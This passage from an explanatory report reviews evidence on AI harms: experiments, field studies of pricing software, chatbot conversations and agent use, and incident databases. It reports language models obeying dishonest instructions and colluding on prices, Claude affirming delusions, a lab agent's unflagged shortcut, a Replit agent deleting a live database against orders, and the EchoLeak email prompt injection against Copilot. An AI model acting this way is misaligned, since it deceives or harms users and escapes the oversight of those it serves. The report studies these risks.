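The second model is equally accurate in both cases, but it misses about eleven times as many errors in the second case. The figure of 60 shared questions is an assumption, because Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models get wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for the plant whose three safeguards all fail in cold weather. Measuring each model's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem.

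Random choice is a low bar for comparison, because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. A shared "error" may also be the right answer if the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and that on one of these they all chose the same answer. In some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed.

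Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgement affects job applicants. They had language models rate real CVs against job descriptions, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were probably unsuited to the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to try. One firm changing its model barely improves the applicant's odds, so by the one-agent test this is a clearer structural risk than the two clashing cars.

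### Cheating by rule and cheating by goal

AI systems affect one another's results, and delegating to them also changes how people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants rolled a die and reported the result, with more money for higher numbers, so anyone could cheat by reporting a higher number than they had rolled.

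Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave a program explicit rules for which number to report for each roll. A third group gave the program only a goal, by choosing a setting between accuracy and profit. All three groups had the same opportunity to cheat, but they differed in how explicit a participant had to be about cheating.

About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules. When they set a goal on a dial, more than 84 per cent cheated to some degree. The dial may explain part of this increase, because the middle of a scale is a natural place to stop, and stopping there meant asking for some false reports. The drop from 95 to 75 per cent is harder to explain this way, since a participant who wrote a rule to report a 1 as a 6 knew exactly what it meant.

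In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They did not always request more cheating from the model than from a person. The larger difference was that the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings that named the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. This compliance is a small, measurable example of what happens when AI replaces people who can refuse an order.

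Whether setting a goal counts as misuse depends on what the person knows. In the die task, the program could raise profit only by lying about the roll. Someone who set the dial to maximum profit must have had a fair idea that the program would lie, even if the dial made it easier not to think about it. Their choice was close to misuse, though it left them some room to deny that they intended the lie.

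A manager who tells an AI system to raise profits is in a different position, because there are many honest ways to do it. Fish and colleagues' instruction to maximize long-run profit is this kind of goal. A merchant who gives it may not know that it leads to collusive prices, in which case it isn't misuse by the definition used here. If the merchant later sees prices rise in step with a rival's and keeps the same instruction, the merchant may then be acting knowingly, and the case starts to look more like the dial.

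This makes it harder to sort incidents by intention. An investigator who looks for a record of a dishonest order will find none if the person gave only a vague goal, whether that person meant no harm or preferred not to ask how the goal would be met.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these experiments were small or imaginary. Participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues could gain only modest sums, and the pricing agents earned no real money. People may cheat less when they could lose a job or harm someone they can see, and more when the reward is a bonus worth a year's pay.

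The groups were also small. The pricing markets had two to four sellers, and it is hard to know which results would carry over to thousands. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million AI agents, but it examined how an attacker could use one doctored image to spread harmful instructions, which is misuse. How fast the instructions spread is still relevant, because the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the affected group doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. An accidental error that spread the same way would leave little time to stop it.

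Artificial settings are common across the field. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 tests of how safely AI agents behave. Most placed the agent in a closed simulation with limited freedom to act, and the simulation's realism affected how safe the agent appeared. They also ran 12 models through four of the tests and found no sign that the tests ranked the models alike. The four tests covered three kinds of risk, so a model may be safe in one way and not in another. Even so, a good result on one test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

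A simple experiment can hide danger as well as exaggerate it. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, but they cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs, published in 2026, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

Most of these experiments include no rules or regulators. One exception is a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, summarized by Lee, in which pairs of language models competed in a simulated market under three conditions: no rule, a written ban on collusion in their instructions, and an outside mechanism that enforced a ban. Enforcement reduced collusion, but the written ban alone did not. This fits the earlier example of two firms that skip their tests until skipping becomes expensive, though a real regulator may not be able to detect violations as easily as an experimenter can.

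The experiments also leave out the firm using the agents. Nobody in them has a deadline, a sales target or a written warning from a colleague, so they provide no evidence on the questions about known hazards and about pressure. In Lee's four frozen Gemini markets, profits fell to less than half the competitive level. A pricing manager who saw this would probably step in, unless the firm had already cut that job to save money.

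## Observations of AI systems in everyday use

Studies of everyday use involve real customers and deadlines, but researchers can't choose who uses AI and often can't find out who does. They can usually measure how much people use it, which is not the same as how much they need it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who starts using an assistant for directions. Because the directions are usually right, the driver stops checking them and becomes more dependent on the assistant. A year later, the driver can't work out the route alone and so is less able to take the decision back. Each change can happen without the next, since someone can ask for directions every day and still know the way.

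### Petrol prices in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office almost at once, so that drivers can find cheap fuel on websites and apps. Rival stations can see the same prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used the records of about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software that learns from data. According to a trade magazine, such software reached German stations in summer 2017.

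There is no public list of the petrol stations that bought the pricing software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in three measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. If the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. In a later version, they dropped the size of price changes and added reactions to oil prices and local weather. That lowered the share to about 20 per cent, according to Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

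Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might be more likely to buy the software and would earn more even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on differences between brands. If a large share of a brand's stations had adopted the software, its head office was probably helping with the cost, for reasons unrelated to any one manager. This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if the brand affected margins through the software alone. It would fail if, for example, a head office promoted the software and also told stations to stop competing on price.

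On average, adoption raised a station's margin (the pump price minus tax and wholesale cost) by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9 per cent. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, margins also stayed the same if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents, about 38 per cent, and pump prices rose by 4 cents, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

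The size of this effect is uncertain. Assad and co-authors estimated it at 28 per cent in a 2020 working paper. For markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40 per cent in 2023, and Ershov put it at 30 per cent in a 2024 talk hosted by MSI, a marketing research institute. Findings on when margins rise have been more consistent. The final version of the working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) again found that they rose only if every station in the market adopted.

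Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. The delay fits laboratory experiments in which such programs slowly learned to keep prices high. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which removes most of the gain from cutting. They did not become more likely to match an increase.

Other explanations are possible. Better demand forecasts could raise margins without weakening competition, but they should have helped stations without competitors too. Shell's 2015 promise to match nearby prices for some customers also raised prices, but leaving out Shell stations and their neighbours made little difference to the results.

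A shared supplier is harder to rule out. If two rivals buy the same software, its developer could build in a rule that softens competition, without the programs having to learn anything. Harrington (2024) treats the German stations as having handed their pricing to an outside developer. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others in the United States brought more than 20 lawsuits on a similar theory against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. A fixed rule should have taken effect sooner than a year after adoption, though a developer could also have adjusted it over time. Assad and colleagues could not check because they did not know which software any station used. The supplier that the trade magazine had named, a2i Systems, told them it had never been active in Germany.

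Another problem is that the study identifies adopters partly by their faster reactions to rivals, which are also part of how stations could keep prices high. Some of the "adopters" may be stations whose owners began to watch the competition more closely. The data would then show that faster pricing weakens competition, whether a person or software sets the prices.

The harm in a single two-station market is not structural under the one-agent test, because one station can keep margins down by refusing the software. But that station gives up the higher margin, and its refusal protects only nearby drivers, so it has almost no effect across the country.

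The study measures use only indirectly, and its one hint of dependence is a software company's statement that 80 to 90 per cent of station owners keep the program's default settings. Nothing in the study suggests that owners have forgotten how to set prices. They could probably go back to setting prices themselves quickly, but they would lose money.

### Conversations that change a person's judgement

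People also hand over decisions to AI privately, one question at a time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-author Raymond Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Take someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. The last case counts even though the person could have written the comment without help, because the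 definition concerns what happens to someone rather than what they are able to do. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because transcripts rarely show what a person values. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent, which removed most misuse. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, distortion of reality is mild when the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe when it confirms a delusion. In conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or having acted on a false belief.

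| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% | 300 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgements or actions were rarer than those with severe potential to distort beliefs, though each kind still accounted for more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and less than 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject.

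These rates depend heavily on the model's judgement. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would meet it whenever the human had not answered "severe". The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and say so.

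In the more serious cases, Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. It told some users that family members or government agencies were persecuting them. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges, and told it when they needed the next one. Some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users did not want to be misled, and nothing suggests that Claude had an aim of its own.

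In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Companies often train chatbots on what people prefer, so these ratings give them a commercial reason to keep the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. But people usually rate an answer before they know how the advice turned out, and some may want to defer to someone.

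The share of rated conversations that were troubling rose over the year, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not say which explanation is right.

The study connects these private conversations to society's loss of influence through competition at work. It argues that before AI agents compete with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If AI users work faster and win, even though their work reflects their own values less, more and more of what the economy and culture produce will drift away from what people want. The study does not test this, and its figures do not fit the argument well. The rates are highest in people's private lives, where there is no commercial pressure to use AI, and lowest in software, where competition to use it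 is intense.

In the study, the model rated each conversation for reliance on AI, counting remarks such as "I can't get through my day without you" as severe. Conversations with higher ratings tended to show more signs of harm. But the model rated each conversation separately, so the data can't show whether the same person came to depend on Claude more over time.

### Agents that choose how to do the work

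*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "delegated discretion" for cases where a user hands over a task along with the judgement about how to do it. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to tidy a folder, rather than asking a program to delete a particular file, leaves the agent to decide what counts as clutter.

Agents can act on such judgements only if they have the tools. For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. A language model sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Stein could match about a quarter of the tools to download figures.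 Among these, tools that change something rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

Most of this increase came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to govern because the same tool can fetch a necessary file or malware. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. Software work still accounted for about 90 per cent of package downloads. Outside finance, Stein found relatively few tools for occupations in which mistakes can have serious consequences, and those tools mostly did the less dangerous parts of the job. For example, medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

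A download shows that someone installed a package, but not that an agent used it. Stein also counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. If a package contains nine tools that change things and one that reads, a user who only wants to read adds nine to the count of action tools. Part of the rise may reflect how developers bundle their tools. Many of the downloads may also come from developers trying things out. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68 per cent of deployments were restrictive, typically allowing an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The download figures are good evidence that agents can do more, but they provide little evidence of how closely people supervise them.

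Passi and Singh studied the supervision of AI agents, partly through fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. The answer was close enough to pass only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

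A scientist at the laboratory described another error that is even easier to miss. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, with Python starting from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label ends up on the wrong frame of the video. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

Reading the full record of an agent's work would catch more of these mistakes, but it takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Checking those messages would take far longer than looking up the answer, so a user in a hurry would probably accept what the agents concluded.

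Passi and Singh argue that supervising an agent requires knowing what it can do, seeing what it is doing, being able to control it and being able to intervene in time. They found that developers concentrate on intervention, through pause buttons and requests for approval, which are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. As a result, a user may nominally supervise an agent while approving steps without understanding them, and may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. More reliable agents can make this worse, because people stop looking for mistakes once mistakes become rare.

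Giving the agent more detailed instructions would let people keep more of the discretion, but it has drawbacks. In one small trial at the laboratory, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but used more computing power, so it cost more to run. The scientists also worried that specifying the whole method would mean doing the hard part themselves. An employer under pressure to save time has a reason to prefer the vague request.

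The laboratory's tests probably understate how hard supervision is, because its researchers set the tasks, knew the right answers and had time to investigate. Most people who use an agent at work have none of these advantages. But Passi and Singh describe particular cases and do not estimate how often agents make such mistakes. They recommend that employers decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or have it redo the work, and give those people the time and training to do so.

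### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

AI companies have handed an especially large amount of work to their own systems. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), AI also collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the company's research.

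Anthropic's models produced the 26 per cent estimate by rating work done under human supervision. This partly involved one model judging another from the same company, and such models tend to make the same mistakes. The estimate also depends on how "helping" is distinguished from "leading". Either problem could make it too high or too low, but neither would easily explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, unless the raters or their instructions changed during that time.

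The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers a June 2026 announcement, and Anthropic put the share above 90 per cent for September in a securities filing. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

One reason may be that people still check the work. The Decoder reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose that writing code took 60 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it took 40. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only two and a half times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). Any further gain would have to come from spending less time on review. Production pressure can therefore build up around a safeguard even though nobody has decided that it is unimportant.

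### Could people still do the work themselves?

The share of work done by AI measures how much people use it, as does Anthropic's finding that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The data don't distinguish users who could immediately go back to writing code by hand from those who could not.

| Source | Use | Dependence | Ability to take decisions back |
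|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues | Inferred from pricing habits | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sharma and colleagues | One week of conversations | Partly, from users' remarks | Not measured |
| *How are AI agents used?* | Downloads of tools | Not measured | Not measured |
| Passi and Singh | Not measured | Not measured | Partly, through obstacles to noticing and correcting errors |
| Anthropic's estimate | Share of work that Claude led | Not measured | Not measured |

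The last column is nearly empty because the ability to take a decision back from AI is visible only when someone tries. Organizations that rehearse working without AI could measure this ability by recording which work stops, how many mistakes staff make and how long they take to catch up. Yearly rehearsals would show whether it was declining. Oberman's model can't fill this gap because it treats people's unaided skill as constant, a limitation Oberman acknowledges.

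## What incident databases show

Incident databases cover AI of every kind, while experiments and field studies each cover one market, product or workplace. The databases therefore come closest to showing how often harm from AI is deliberate. The deliberate share of the harm they record has risen year after year. But most of their records come from news reports, and journalists can seldom find out what a company knew beforehand or what deadlines it faced.

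### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of any alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted the AI industry to learn from failures as aviation does. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it before adding it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former editors.

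The database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new incidents from May to July, which brought the highest incident number to 1,618. Atherton counted 108 in the three months to January.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection that does not rely on submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software filters out unrelated news and sorts the remaining events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. By mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

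That is roughly ten times as many as in the AI Incident Database, but "hazard" is a loose category. The OECD applied it to the funding of AI-enabled weapons that had not yet hurt anyone. Its list also includes a company's study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarizes an incident and assigns a cause and a type of risk. It then rates the severity of each harm from a bare list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to errors. The model also writes a short justification for each decision so that a person can check it.

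### What "intentional" means

MIT's causal taxonomy classifies incidents by whether the main cause was a human, an AI or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. An outcome is intentional, even without malice, if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. If a company expects its system to treat some customers unfairly and uses it anyway, the result could count as intentional even though the company only wanted to save money.

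The AI Incident Database has a page with these codes for 988 incidents.

| What the coding asks | Answers |
|---|---|
| Was the outcome intentional? | Unintentional 560 (57%), intentional 416 (42%), other 12 (1%) |
| What was the main cause? | AI 699 (71%), human 281 (28%), other 8 (1%) |
| Which area of risk? (five largest) | Malicious actors 283 (29%), AI failures and limitations 261 (26%), discrimination and toxicity 219 (22%), misinformation 109 (11%), privacy and security 76 (8%) |

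The 416 intentional incidents are not all misuse, because only 283 incidents fall under malicious actors and at least 133 of the intentional ones therefore belong to another area. The share of misuse is probably between 29 and 42 per cent.

An intentional incident with an AI as its main cause doesn't have to involve a rogue AI either. There must be at least 127 such incidents, because humans and "other" causes together account for only 289. But under the taxonomy, an AI is the cause whenever the harm arises from something the system did, such as generating harmful content. A faked nude photograph could therefore count as intentional and caused by AI, even though the intent was the user's.

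The taxonomy has a separate category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. This category is one of several under AI failures and limitations, an area with 261 incidents. Of those, 253 are classified as lack of capability or robustness, so at most eight involve AI pursuing its own goals, less than 1 per cent of all incidents the page covers. The page covers well under two-thirds of the incidents now in the database, so it may miss recent cases involving agents.

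### The growth of deliberate harm

MIT reports that the share of incidents that were intentional and the share caused mainly by humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a category that includes sexual fakes and cheating at school, also grew as a share of the total, while the share caused by lack of capability or robustness fell. Incidents involving software that generates images, video or voices have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of all incidents.

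In another summary of the tracker's data, MIT reports that about half of all incidents were intentional and that deepfake video was the most common purpose of the systems involved. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents from 2025 in the database, 179 of which involved deepfakes (reported in TechRound, 2026).

The intentional share's four consecutive rises are the strongest evidence for the misuse half of the actor-based framework. A steady reporting bias could make the share too high in every year, but it could not make the share rise. The rise also has an obvious cause, which is that anyone can now fake a face or a voice cheaply. In 2021, a prediction that people would increasingly use AI to cheat and humiliate one another would have been more accurate than a prediction of mostly malfunctions. These figures predate the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026, which will probably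 push the intentional share higher.

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues hand-coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, or 40 per cent, more than any other cause. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found that most of the harm occurred without malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

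Unintentional harms can increase even as deliberate harms make up a growing share of incidents. Suppose a database adds 100 incidents one year, 60 of them unintentional, and 300 a few years later, 150 of them unintentional. The unintentional share has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, but the number of unintentional incidents has more than doubled.

### Studies that code causes more finely

Li and colleagues allowed an incident to have several causes. When a lawyer submitted false AI-generated information to a court, for example, they coded both the model's invention and the lawyer's failure to check it. They recorded 301 problems in how people used AI, 118 in how developers built and tested it, 112 in its design and 9 in its release. Not all of the 301 were misuse. Besides malicious use, they include 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI work as human, and 23 in which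 people used AI for professional work without properly checking it.

Companies may often release products too early despite the low figure for release. The category covers only limitations the developer didn't disclose and uses it didn't anticipate, so it excludes launches rushed to meet a deadline. The researchers were also looking for the problem that contributed most directly to the harm, so a faked video counts as malicious use whatever led the toolmaker to release the tool without safeguards. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected to this focus on the last step in the chain of causes.

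*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) reports very different results. It covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, drawn from AIAAIC, a public repository that Li and colleagues also used. Organizational causes appeared in 58 per cent of the incidents, human causes in 34 per cent, technical causes in 12 per cent, developers' choices of function in 5 per cent and governmental causes in 4 per cent. The shares total more than 100 per cent because some incidents had more than one cause.

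The 58 per cent figure supports the organizational framework less strongly than it appears to. The category includes companies that used people's data without asking, broke the law or sold private conversations. Many of them seem to have known what they were doing, which makes them closer to Vaughan's "amoral calculator" than to an organization that had stopped noticing danger. A few cases fit the framework better, such as a hiring chatbot whose rushed launch left applicants' data exposed. The sample also consists of incidents that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethics problems, so it provides little evidence about crashes or other accidents.

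The studies disagree partly because they classify the same kind of event differently. When a scammer's fake video spreads on social media, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* can record both the scammer's abuse of the tool and the platform's lack of a policy on AI fakes. Li and colleagues' scheme has no category for the platform's role. Neither approach is wrong, but the first will produce a higher count of organizational causes from the same set of events.

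*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) compiles 487 records about AI agents from news reports, security advisories, court documents and other sources. It excludes deepfakes and separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack, or an attempt, outside the laboratory | 110 | 92 |
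| A failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw disclosed responsibly, usually before anyone exploited it | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Nobody had attacked the agent. Failures of this kind account for 87 of the registry's 184 records with real harm, almost as many as attacks. The registry includes some robots and self-driving vehicles. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, attacks account for 44 records and these failures for 34. By either count, misuse makes up a much smaller share of the records for agents than in databases with many deepfakes.

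"No adversary" means that no attacker triggered the failure. The agent could still have been pursuing an aim of its own, so these records are evidence against misuse as the explanation, but they don't show how many failures were plain mistakes.

Raw shares from the registry can be misleading because records about different kinds of system come from different mixes of sources. Among generative agents that acted, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of records about assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. Researchers had found many of the assistants' flaws before anyone came to harm, while most records about autonomous systems came from actual attacks and failures. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the figures were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems.

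Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest. It gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate failures that involve no attacker. One curator assigned the labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them. Kumar and colleagues point out that InjecAgent, a popular set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only attacks, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a database unprompted.

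### Which harms leave a record

Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, but there is no obvious day to report a harm that builds up over months or years. The higher petrol prices that Assad and colleagues linked to pricing software could cost German drivers a great deal of money without giving newspapers a specific event to cover.

The MIT taxonomy has categories for such harms, including over-reliance on AI, loss of human control, competition between developers and failures of governance. These categories belong to two areas of risk that are not among the five largest. If each of the 988 incidents is assigned to one area, those two together account for only 40 incidents, or 4 per cent, including harms to jobs and the environment. This figure reflects how rarely people report structural harms as incidents, not how common the harms are.

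Journalists also prefer stories that are surprising or easy to understand. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes are over-represented for this reason, and that problems during development are under-represented because companies have little incentive to reveal them. For example, if frauds and malfunctions were equally common, but the press reported one fraud in ten and one malfunction in fifty, a database would contain five frauds for every malfunction.

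The databases could also understate the share of incidents that are misuse. Small scams are so common that most never make the news, whereas reporters cover many crashes involving a Tesla on Autopilot. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among 962 incidents. So the true share of misuse could be higher or lower than the databases show.

Changes in what journalists find interesting could also explain part of the upward trend. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some has grown relative to others. Ordinary chatbot errors may no longer be news. The volume of coverage matters too. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

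Even a well-reported incident usually lacks an account from inside the company. Editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to collect official responses from developers and the organizations that use their systems, but Richards and colleagues found reports tagged as responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents. Just five of those reports were official statements volunteered by a company, and none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

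Coders' forms seldom have fields for this information. The OECD's categories include sector, country, people affected, severity and type of harm. MIT's taxonomy can record that a human was the main cause, but not whether that person was a swindler, a tired operator or a manager who had overruled a warning. Of the five questions for comparing the two frameworks, the one about a person's intent can often be answered from a news report, but the answers about earlier warnings and deadlines will mostly be "unknown". A simple count of causes is therefore biased towards the actor-based framework.

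### How reliable is the coding?

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of machine coding on ten incidents. Two experts read the reports separately, then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the settled answers more often than the two experts had agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, because the figures on intention depend on the causal coding.

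Ten incidents is a small sample, however. A model that miscodes a quarter of all incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting all ten right (0.75 to the power of 10). The experts and the models also worked from the same news reports, and the experts were told to ignore anything else they knew. If a report leaves out a manager's decision, the expert and the model will both miss it and still agree with each other. The test shows that a model can read a report much as a person does, but not that the report gives the right cause.

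Severity is harder to code. The two experts' agreement on it was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In earlier spot checks by Mylius, the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents.

This makes it difficult to correct another weakness of the counts, which is that they weight every incident equally. A fake photograph adds as much to the total as a faulty system that affects thousands of people. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a whole malware campaign is a single record, however many victims it had.

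The databases also don't record how much people use AI, so a growing total of incidents doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. If incidents double while use grows fivefold, the number of incidents per use falls by 60 per cent.

### What a better record would hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes looking for three kinds of cause. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. To find these causes, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system and its recent changes, and details of the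 tools it used.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Public advisories described the flaw but did not explain why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the instructions for its user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The activity logs and the model's written reasoning could help distinguish these explanations, though written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

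Such detail would help most with question 5, on whether a system was pursuing its assigned task or an aim of its own, and less with the questions about the company. Ezell and colleagues draw on an aviation scheme that traces accidents through four levels: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions beforehand and the unsafe act. Their own three categories have no clear equivalent of the first two levels. An investigator using them might learn that a filter had missed a malicious email, but not that a manager had refused an engineer's request for a better one.

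*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filling this gap. It recommends that companies keep dated records of changes to safeguards, oversight and operating procedures. Its reporting template includes organizational context and governance gaps among the possible causes and lets people mark many answers as known, estimated or unknown. But the template's questions about causes do not specifically mention earlier warnings or deadlines.

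Databases could fix that by recording the date and wording of any earlier warning that named the hazard, and the reason someone gave at the time for removing or skipping a safeguard. It would also help to replace the single label "intentional" with separate entries for what a person wanted and what the AI system was pursuing. Recording how many people were harmed and how much the system was used would let researchers compare risks as well as count events.

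Companies have little reason to volunteer most of this. The European Union's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but not near misses. California's law covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither law would normally require a report when a manager ignores a warning and no harm results.

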